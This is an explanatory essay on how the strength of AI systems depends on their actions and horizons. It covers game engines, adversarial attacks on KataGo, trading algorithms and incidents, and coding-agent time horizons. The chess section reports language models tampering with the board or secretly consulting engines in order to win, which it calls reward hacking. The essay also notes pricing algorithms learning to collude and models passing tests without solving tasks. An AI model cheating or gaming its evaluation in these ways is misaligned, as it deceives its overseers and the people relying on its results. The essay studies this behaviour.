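General-purpose language models can attempt any game, but the available tests put them far below specialized engines at chess. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) tested several models against weakened versions of Stockfish, with the models choosing from a list of candidate moves. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about level with a version rated 2200, roughly the strength of a very good club player. DeepSeek V3.2 and several others did little or no better than random choice against a version rated 1320. When Epoch AI released *Chess Puzzles* in December 2025, models also had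 room to improve on that test, which requires finding the single best move in a position. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better on both tests.

### A vast number of actions in one game

Chess and Go offer at most a few hundred legal moves at a time. In StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies, a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, compared with 18 in Atari games, according to *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023). DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the level of the best human StarCraft II players in 2019.

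This number is so large because the numbers of options for each part of an action multiply. *StarCraft II* (2017), which introduced the software that lets AI programs play the game, lists about 300 basic actions. Many of them require further choices, such as a point on the screen. If the screen has 64 × 64 points, an order to move has 4,096 versions. Drawing a box around units requires two points, so it has almost 17 million versions.

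The total depends heavily on what counts as one action. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) describes two ways of counting that give about 10⁸ and more than 10¹⁰ actions for the same game. Many of these actions also have the same effect, since it rarely matters whether a soldier goes to one point or the point next to it. Even if all 10²⁶ actions had different effects, they would provide only 86 bits of empowerment per step, compared with about 4 for Atari.

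AlphaStar's actions affect only the game. It cannot order goods or send an email, so its action space is narrow in the sense that matters here, and it belongs in the same cell of the grid as Leela.

Having more actions to choose from makes learning harder. *AlphaStar Unplugged* is about learning StarCraft from recordings of human games. Even millions of these games contain only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of situation and action, so a program has to evaluate most actions without data on their results.

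### Blind spots in superhuman play

A program that can beat every human champion can still lose to a weak player who knows a flaw in its play. Wang and colleagues trained programs called adversaries to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversaries played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies.

The first adversary gets KataGo to end the game too early, but a simple extra rule prevents this. The second gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually predicts a win with more than 99% confidence for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

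This adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, yet it won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo only somewhat, perhaps because the search relies on the same network that misjudges the ring. At 10 million simulations per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

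The adversary is a poor Go player that even amateurs beat, but people can learn its trick. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a KataGo program on a public Go server. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to win.

A single rating can't describe KataGo's strength. Ratings rely on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. But KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. KataGo's optimization power also depends on its opponent, and a high average over ordinary games is weak evidence of how it performs in the worst case.

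Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added positions with such rings to its training. For the second, the researchers trained an adversary and then trained KataGo to beat it, repeating this for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

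| Defense | New adversary's wins at 65,536 simulations per move |
|---|---|
| Training on positions with rings | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

The defenses partly worked. Programs that trained against a particular adversary soon beat it nearly every time, and new adversaries needed more computation or won less often against programs that searched more. One new adversary beat the program from the nine rounds in 81% of games when the program ran 512 simulations per move, but in only 4% when it ran 4,096. Small variations on the ring still beat the programs, although people find these variations no harder to defend against. Another adversary found a completely different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

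Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself never faces an opponent that exploits its undetected mistakes, so its training games may contain few positions that would correct them. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable. But Go should be easy to defend, since the rules are fixed and an attacker can only place stones or pass.

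### Chess with a command line

KataGo's opponents could exploit its weaknesses only through legal moves. In early 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, gave language models a wider range of actions. The models played black against Stockfish and had to win. They entered their chess moves through a computer's command line, as Morris (2025) explains in *Sore loser*, so they could also run other commands. The goal was the usual one in chess, but the models could also interfere with the game.

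Some models tampered with the game or had a chess engine choose their moves. In one losing position, OpenAI's o1-preview reasoned that its task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly. The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model between January 10 and February 13, 2025, according to Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025).

| Model | Games in which it tried to cheat |
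|---|---|
| o3 | 74%, counting only attempts to alter the board |
| o1-preview | 37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 8% to 15%, depending on the account |
| o1-mini | None |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Only with further prompting |

The figures for DeepSeek R1 differ partly because the accounts define cheating differently. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) gives 8% for attempts to alter the board. Mindplex's *AI models cheat at chess without being told* reports 11 of 74 games (15%). It also reports that o1-preview tried to cheat in 45 of 122 games but won only seven times. Most attempts failed, so having more actions available evidently didn't mean the model could use them well.

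The study's definition of cheating included unexpected moves, because a model might make them to confuse the engine. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, object that such a move could simply be a bad one. They accept that o3 often cheated, because it tried to alter the board in 74% of its games. They also complain that research of this kind often lacks control conditions and describes models as if they had human intentions.

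The wording of the task also matters. If a model is given a command line and asked to beat a powerful engine, it isn't obvious that only chess moves are allowed. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined a related test from 2026 that asked models to beat the best chess algorithms. Cheating fell sharply when one sentence of the instructions was changed to ask models to demonstrate their chess ability against other players instead. Some of the apparent cheating may therefore have happened because the models understood the rules differently.

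Some models try to cheat even when the instructions imply honest play. *CheatBench* tests this with chess and Go games in which the model starts from a favorable position against another model and has a game engine within reach. Grok 4.7 tried to use the engine in every game, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 93% of games, GPT-6 Astra in 25% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 2%. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to check. It is also a problem in programming, where a model may pass the tests without solving the task.

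These experiments come close to holding the goal fixed while widening the range of available actions. The wider range made cheating possible, but whether a model cheated depended on the model, its interpretation of the task, and the software connecting it to the computer. When Phan and colleagues replaced each developer's own software with a general-purpose alternative, Muse Spark 1.3's cheating rate in the games rose from 50% to 94%, while Kimi K3's fell from 31% to 14%.

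## Automated trading: few kinds of action, real consequences

Most trading programs have fewer kinds of action than a chess-playing model with a command line. They can place, change or cancel orders to buy or sell. An order specifies what to trade, how much, when and often at what price. But these orders change prices that other people depend on.

Horizons in trading vary widely. A program that constantly offers to buy and sell may react within microseconds and hold a stock for seconds. One that sells a large holding for a pension fund works over minutes, hours or days, and one that picks investments may keep them for months. The selling program is the easiest to analyze because somebody has already decided what to sell and how much, so it only has to choose when.

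### Selling a large holding

*Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) analyzes the tradeoff in how fast to sell. Selling quickly pushes the price down, because only so many people want to buy at any moment, but selling slowly leaves time for the price to fall for other reasons.

Their model has two kinds of price impact. Temporary impact affects only the trade that causes it, while permanent impact lowers the price for all later trades too. If permanent impact is proportional to the number of shares sold, it costs about the same in total however the seller spreads the sales, so we can ignore it when comparing schedules. With one sale per day, the seller then minimizes

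cost = h × (n₁² + n₂² + …) + λσ² × (x₁² + x₂² + …)

Here n is the number of shares sold each day, x is the number left at the end of that day, and σ is the typical daily price change. Each share sold lowers that day's price by h. The first part of the formula is the expected loss from this temporary impact. The second part is the variance of the proceeds multiplied by λ, which measures how much the seller dislikes risk.

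Suppose a fund has 100,000 shares to sell. Every 1,000 shares sold in a day lower that day's price by 1 cent, and the price typically moves by $1 a day. Selling everything on the first day lowers the price by $1 and costs the fund $100,000. Selling half on each of two days costs only $50,000, but a typical overnight price change then raises or lowers the fund's proceeds by $50,000.

| Equal sales over | Impact cost | Typical gain or loss from price changes | Total for a relaxed seller (λ = 10⁻⁶) | Total for a cautious seller (λ = 10⁻⁵) |
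|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 days | $50,000 | $50,000 | $52,500 | $75,000 |
| 5 days | $20,000 | $110,000 | $32,000 | $140,000 |
| 10 days | $10,000 | $169,000 | $38,500 | $295,000 |

Of these four schedules, the relaxed seller should choose five days and the cautious seller two. Both can do better by selling more at the start, when they have the most shares at risk. Without a deadline, the cautious seller's best plan is to sell about 62% of the remaining shares each day, which reduces the total from $75,000 to $61,800. The relaxed seller should sell 27% of the remaining shares each day, for a total of $27,000. After three days, the cautious seller has sold 94% of the shares and the relaxed seller 61%. Disliking risk therefore shortens the plan, much as a low discount factor would.

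The model assumes that past price changes don't predict later ones, so the seller can set the whole schedule in advance. It also assumes that impact is proportional to the size of the trade. In real markets, the average price change during a large order grows roughly with the square root of the order's size, according to the lecture slides *Market impact models and optimal execution algorithms*. An order four times as large therefore moves the price about twice as far.

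### The flash crash

On May 6, 2010, a trader used a much cruder program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of US stocks. The sale was worth $4.1 billion, according to *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The program sent orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and completed the sale within 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's summary of the official report, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. That afternoon the Dow Jones Industrial Average, another index of US stocks, fell by nearly 1,000 points in minutes before recovering, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*.

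The program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. Each minute, it would sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, so if 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 9,000 in the next. But volume can also rise when trading programs pass the same contracts back and forth, even though few buyers want to keep them.

Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, drew a similar lesson in their final report. High volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity, which is the ability to trade without moving the price much. The passage reprinted in *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010) adds that selling programs and other trading algorithms can quickly erode liquidity when they interact. As traders withdrew, some individual stocks and funds changed hands at absurd prices,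 according to Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The brokerage firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of an error on the morning of August 1, 2012. Its order router divided customers' orders into smaller ones, sent them to trading venues, and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

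1. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades, and did not retest the old feature.
2. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work.
3. On August 1, orders meant for the new software activated the old feature on the eighth server. Without a working count, it kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests.
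4. While looking for the problem, staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, so the old feature started running there too.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 per second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the orders.

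In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades during those minutes, and the price moved by over 10%. As a result, other traders got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, in the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

Both events resulted from failures of rules or from interaction between programs, not from long-term planning. Knight's router had no goal that favored a huge loss, and the program in the flash crash was designed only to sell contracts. The harm was a side effect, so it adds nothing to either program's optimization power. It happened because a few kinds of order, repeated very quickly, can affect everyone who trades at the same prices.

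### Learning to keep prices high

Changing only the discount factor while keeping the actions fixed can help show what a longer horizon adds. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) did this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* with algorithms that set the prices of competing products.

In the main experiment, two simulated firms repeatedly chose one of 15 prices at the same time. Each algorithm knew only the two prices from the previous round and started with no information about the market. It kept a table with an estimated long-run profit for every price it could choose after every pair of previous prices, which makes 15 × 225 = 3,375 entries. After each round, it updated one entry:

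new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + γ × best estimate for the next round)

The learning rate α sets how much each new result counts. For example, with α = 0.15 and γ = 0.95, an old estimate of 10, a profit of 0.5 and a best next estimate of 11 give a new estimate of 10.14. This method is called Q-learning. The algorithms chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate.

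The pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating. Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0% for ordinary competition to 100% for firms acting as a single monopoly. With two firms and a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the algorithms averaged about 85%. This fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

High profits could mean that the algorithms had not learned that a lower price would attract customers. To check, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its price too, and then both gradually returned to high prices, usually within five to seven rounds. In over 95% of cases, this short price war made the original cut unprofitable.

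Such a threat works only if the firm gives enough weight to later profits. Suppose a firm earns 3 per round while prices stay high. If it cuts its price, it earns 5 once and 2 per round after that. Keeping prices high is worth 3/(1 − γ), while cutting is worth 5 + 2γ/(1 − γ). High prices are the better choice only if γ is above 2/3, which corresponds to a horizon of roughly three rounds.

The simulations largely fit this logic. As γ fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit measure dropped from over 80% to 16%, although the available prices stayed the same. Even the 16% overstates the remaining cooperation, because rounding to the nearest available price could account for about 12%. Below 0.35, profits rose slightly again, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to the effect of γ on learning. Profits also stayed low when the algorithms had no memory of past prices, because they couldn't respond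 to a price cut.

So a longer horizon let the sellers cooperate at their customers' expense. But with typical settings, the algorithms took about 850,000 rounds to reach stable behavior. That is about ten days if they change prices every second, or more than 2,000 years if they change them once a day. Prices started to rise much earlier, and Calvano and colleagues leave open how long the process would take in practice.

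### Two ways to trade less

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put similar algorithms into a simulated financial market. In each round, two speculators know the true value of an asset and decide how much to buy or sell. Other participants include noise traders, who trade at random, and investors who respond to the price but ignore news about the asset's value. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders from the speculators and the noise traders.

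Buying heavily on good news raises the price that both speculators pay. Their combined profit is higher if both hold back, but each could earn more in any one round by trading harder at the other's expense. The algorithms learned to hold back in one of two ways.

The first resembles the price wars in Calvano's experiment. If the last price moved only moderately in response to news, both algorithms trade cautiously. After a large move, both trade aggressively, which reduces their profits for a round or two. With little random trading and many investors who ignore news, the speculators' profits were about 10% above the competitive level. Their extra profit disappeared when the researchers stopped giving the algorithms the last price.

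The second way comes from a flaw in learning. An algorithm that trades aggressively and has bad luck records a large loss, so it rarely trades that way again and its low estimate of the strategy persists. If it has good luck instead, it overestimates the strategy but keeps using it, which gradually corrects the estimate. This happened when random trading was heavy or few investors ignored news, because the price then revealed little about the other speculator. When the researchers forced one algorithm to trade more aggressively for a round, the other didn't respond.

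| | Price-based punishment | Learning error |
|---|---|---|
| **When it appears** | Little random trading and many investors who ignore news | Heavy random trading, or few investors who ignore news |
| **Response to a rival that trades harder** | Both trade harder in the next round | None |
| **Effect of raising γ from 0.05 to 0.95** | Extra profits grow | Almost none |

High profits alone therefore don't show that trading algorithms are far-sighted. The distinction also matters for regulation. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting the algorithms' memory might prevent the first kind of collusion but make the second worse.

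*Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects to the word "collusion" because the Wharton paper itself says there was no agreement or intent. Calvano and colleagues also reserve the word for cases with a system of rewards and punishments, which would exclude the learning error. But this is mainly a dispute about terms, since either way other participants lose money and prices carry less information about what assets are worth.

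The realism of the simulations is a more serious problem. The algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle, which would take between three and 8,500 years at one round per second during US stock market hours. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, asked whether traders train algorithms for that long and whether they have enough data to do so. The simulated market also kept the same rules throughout, although real market conditions change over time.

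Dou and colleagues reply to part of this by pointing out that hedge funds often train trading programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones. Simulation makes long training possible, but what a program learns may not carry over to real markets if the simulation is wrong. The researchers call their experiments a proof of concept, which seems fair.

### Language models as traders

The simulated speculators knew what each asset was worth, but real traders have to forecast it, and competition makes this hard. If many traders expect a stock to rise next month, they buy it now, and much of the rise happens immediately. A program with a long horizon gains little from a forecast that other traders have already acted on.

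In October 2025 the research firm Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies in a contest called Alpha Arena. The models traded for 17 days without human input, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. The final balances come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

| Model | Final balance | Return |
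|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Four of the six models ended with less than the $10,000 they started with. A different end date would have changed the ranking. ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition* reported that DeepSeek was in first place after nine days, with $22,031. It then lost nearly all of that gain. In a separate live test on currency markets, described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, Qwen again came first, with a gain of 9.9%, but DeepSeek lost 15.1%. Models that traded more often or took more risk didn't reliably earn more.

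*When Agents Trade* (2025) reported more encouraging results from another live test, in which language-model agents often did better than buying an asset and holding it. But the results depended heavily on the combination of model and trading software. One agent's return on Tesla shares ranged from −39% with GPT-4.1 to +22% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Tests on past prices can cover more time and many more runs than live tests, but they may leak information about the future. A model trading on 2022 prices, for example, may have learned from its training data which stocks later went up. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) gives this as one reason for testing models in live markets.

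In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested agents on past prices, with precautions against such leaks. The test covered a rally, a long decline and a crash in US stocks. Agents saw each headline only after it was published, and they traded each period both with and without the real names. Wang measured alpha, the part of a return that general market movements and common investment styles don't explain. If the market rises by 10% and an agent's stocks usually move 1.2 times as much as the market, the expected gain is about 12%. A return of 13% would then include only about one percentage point of alpha, which could be luck.

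Across 91 runs of six models, no agent had a statistically significant alpha. Market movements and investment styles accounted for a median of 78% of the return, and the agents did no better than randomly chosen stocks from the same sectors. They favored companies with positive news, but they earned just as much when Wang removed the headlines.

Luck made a large difference. Two runs of the same model over the same period, with only the random seed changed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If results follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation is about 4.6 points. Detecting a true difference of 2 points between two models would then take more than 40 runs of each, and Alpha Arena had only one run per model. Even that many runs would show only which model did better in that particular market.

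The agents were much better at following instructions than at picking stocks. When Wang added one rule about holding cash to the prompt, a GPT-based agent reduced the share of its money in stocks by an average of 30 percentage points, and the share fell in all six comparisons.

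## Code generation: from choosing among samples to days of work

A trading agent can affect the market only through its orders. A language model that writes a program can have a wider range of effects, although each step adds only a few characters to a text. Once a computer runs that text, the program can do whatever the computer permits, such as deleting files, sending emails, placing orders or starting other programs.

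The breadth of code generation therefore depends on execution rights, the permissions a program has when it runs. These determine which files the program can open, whether it can use the network, and which accounts it can log into. A short program that deletes every file it can reach does no lasting harm in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains only copies. The same program could destroy years of records if it ran with an administrator's permissions on a company's server.

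Code can also have effects long after somebody writes it. Knight Capital's losses came from a feature that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. Even a model with a short horizon, which only tries to pass today's tests, may write code that runs for years.

Very few possible texts are useful programs, so a model needs a way to find them. It can write many complete programs and keep one that works, or write one and revise it until it works.

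### Writing many programs and keeping one

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes an early system that relied on writing a huge number of programs for each programming contest problem. AlphaCode discarded the programs that failed the example tests and grouped the rest by similarity so that it had to submit only a few. It did about as well as the median competitor on the contest site Codeforces.

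Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much extra attempts add. They distinguish coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct, from precision, the ability to pick out the correct attempt. To estimate coverage for k attempts, they generated a larger number N, counted the C correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random k of them would include a correct one:

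chance = 1 − (ways to choose k from the N − C wrong attempts) / (ways to choose k from all N)

If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, for example, the probability that a random 3 of them include at least one correct attempt is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Coverage is the average of this probability over all problems.

| Model and task | Coverage with one attempt | Coverage with many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, real software issues (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% with 250 |
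| Gemma-2B, contest problems | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M, math problems | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 |
| All eight Pythia models, contest problems | 0% | 0% with 10,000 |

On the software issues, each tenfold increase in attempts raised coverage by about 17 percentage points on average. For Gemma-2B, each tenfold increase multiplied coverage by about 4.3. The Pythia models gained nothing on contest problems because they never wrote a correct program to select.

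These gains are much slower than they would be if all issues were equally hard. If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of success on every issue, 10 attempts would solve 82% of them and 250 would solve practically all. Evidently the model solves some issues on most attempts and others perhaps once in hundreds.

Brown and colleagues found that coverage often follows a simple curve:

coverage ≈ exp(a × kᵇ)

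A curve through the two measurements for the software issues has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It gives coverage of 32% for 10 attempts, 50% for 100 and 65% for 1,000. The gain per tenfold increase in attempts therefore stays fairly steady for a while, then shrinks as coverage approaches 100%. By the earlier best-of-n formula, every tenfold increase adds about 3.3 bits, but how many more problems get solved depends on the problems.

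Several attempts by a weak model can be cheaper than one attempt by a strong one. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. A single attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51, and one with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. These prices and models are from 2024, but the tradeoff still exists.

### The checker sets the limit

The comparison above assumes that we can tell which attempt is correct. The project's own tests show this for the software issues. Mathematical word problems have no such tests, so Brown and colleagues tried two common substitutes: taking the most frequent answer and having another model score the answers. As Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem, its coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share of problems for which either method picked the right answer rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%.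 Taking the most frequent answer fails when the correct one appears only once in a thousand attempts.

Tests can also fail by accepting wrong programs. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a model's programs is correct, and another 2 in 1,000 are wrong but pass the tests. Two thirds of the passing programs are then wrong, and generating a million more doesn't change that proportion. More attempts only make it more likely that something passes. To make a passing program more likely to be correct, the programmer needs better tests.

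AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a checker's scores on earlier programs to guide later ones, unlike independent sampling. It keeps its best programs, has language models change them, and runs and scores the new versions. High-scoring versions serve as examples for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. It also found a scheduling rule that frees up an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

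An evolutionary search works best with a score that can improve gradually, such as running time, because small improvements show which candidates to build on. A test that only passes or fails gives it little guidance. The search also optimizes only what the score measures, so if the score omits something important, such as memory use, the search may make it worse.

### Editing, running and revising

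Most programmers write one program, run it, read the error message and fix the problem, rather than writing a hundred complete programs and keeping the best. A coding agent works the same way. It reads the existing code, changes some of it, runs the tests, and uses the output to decide on its next change. Each pass through this loop gives the model information it didn't have when it started.

Feedback has to come from a reliable source. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that simply asking a model to reconsider can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and recommends counting these spoiled answers as well as the repaired ones. An error message is better feedback because it comes from the computer. It can also stop errors from compounding if the agent understands and acts on it.

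Early agents often didn't. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read a random sample of failed runs by two OpenAI models, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and the later reasoning model o1.

| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 (31 runs) | o1 (32 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up too early | 8 | 16 |
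| Made an error in calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Planned badly or chose the wrong tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The newer model, o1, had mostly stopped repeating failed actions. It gave up early more often, but it also solved more tasks, so the ones it failed were harder. The sample is small, but the result fits the researchers' general impression that models had become better at adapting to their mistakes.

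A developer with enough money can also run an agent loop many times on the same task and keep the best result, provided there is a good way to recognize it. In the experiment with 250 attempts per software issue, each attempt was a complete run in which the model used tools to look through the code and edit it.

Execution rights matter earlier when a model runs its code in a loop. If a model only writes a program, a person can read it before anyone runs it. But an agent runs code from its first few steps, usually before anyone has read it, so the sandbox has to be in place before the work begins.

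### Task length in human time

Agents now finish tasks that would take a person hours or days. METR measures this with what it calls a time horizon, which, despite the name, is a measure of task length. Kwa and colleagues introduced the method:

1. Collect software tasks that a computer can score automatically. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, which takes eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.
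2. Pay skilled people to do the tasks. The original study used over 800 timed attempts, adding up to 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes 30 minutes and another takes 2 hours, the task counts as 1 hour long.
3. Run each AI agent on every task several times and record the successes.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and find the length at which this chance is 50%.

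The curve is a logistic function:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With logarithms to base 2 and β = 0.6, an agent with a two-hour horizon would have these chances:

| Task length | Chance of success |
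|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

In this example the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is typical. Kwa and colleagues found it was four to six times shorter, depending on the model. An agent that can do two-hour tasks half the time is therefore reliable only on much shorter ones.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether the data fit a constant rate of failure, like radioactive decay. With a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. The actual gap is larger, which suggests that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as the software issues did. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks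 between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% chance of success mostly describes our uncertainty about which kind of task the agent has received.

### What the time horizon leaves out

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, partly because they can write code in one go and need to look up less. Solving a thousand one-hour math problems counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times, not as doing one long task, because a thousand people could share the work. METR has in mind long tasks such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

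The people in the comparison have about five years of experience on average, but they are also at a disadvantage because they have never seen the project before. On a small set of real changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintain it. The agents did about as well as predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than predicted from the maintainers' times. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a freelancer new to the project than by an employee who knows it well.

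Real work is also often messier than the test tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 factors, such as whether the environment changes during the work, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks even after accounting for task length. Agents struggled particularly when they got no clear feedback or had to find the information they needed. But their performance improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks.

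### From two seconds to a working week

In the original study, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. Later estimates show faster growth.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
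| November 2026 | Recent frontier models | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

The January estimate comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. On the new set, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models make the trend steeper, so part of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 hardly changed.

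The revision also raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR had human timings for only 5 of these and estimated the rest.

Agents soon reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval was wide because the model could already do most of the longest tasks. Of 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and 4 reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March she expected over 100. METR warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours on this set of tasks are unreliable.

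Cotra also doubts that the measure makes sense for much longer projects. Several people can't usefully split up the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on everything before it. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a project of several years nearly always has to be divided. If long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some managing others.

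She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on large projects benefit from understanding the whole in ways that no list of tasks captures. Dividing up a six-month project well enough that no one needs that understanding might take two months. Still, agents are cheap to run and don't tire of tedious work, so they can keep far more detailed records than people do. On long software projects, good records could largely replace a long planning depth.

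*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and also gives the 3.6-month doubling time.

The models did worse on work that required judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when the models had to design new tests of AI ability, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Training may explain the difference. Developers can reward a model thousands of times for code that passes tests, but it may take months to learn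 whether a new research direction was a good choice, and people may still disagree about it afterward. Even short tasks of this kind are hard for the same reason that distant rewards are hard to learn from.

### How solid are the numbers?

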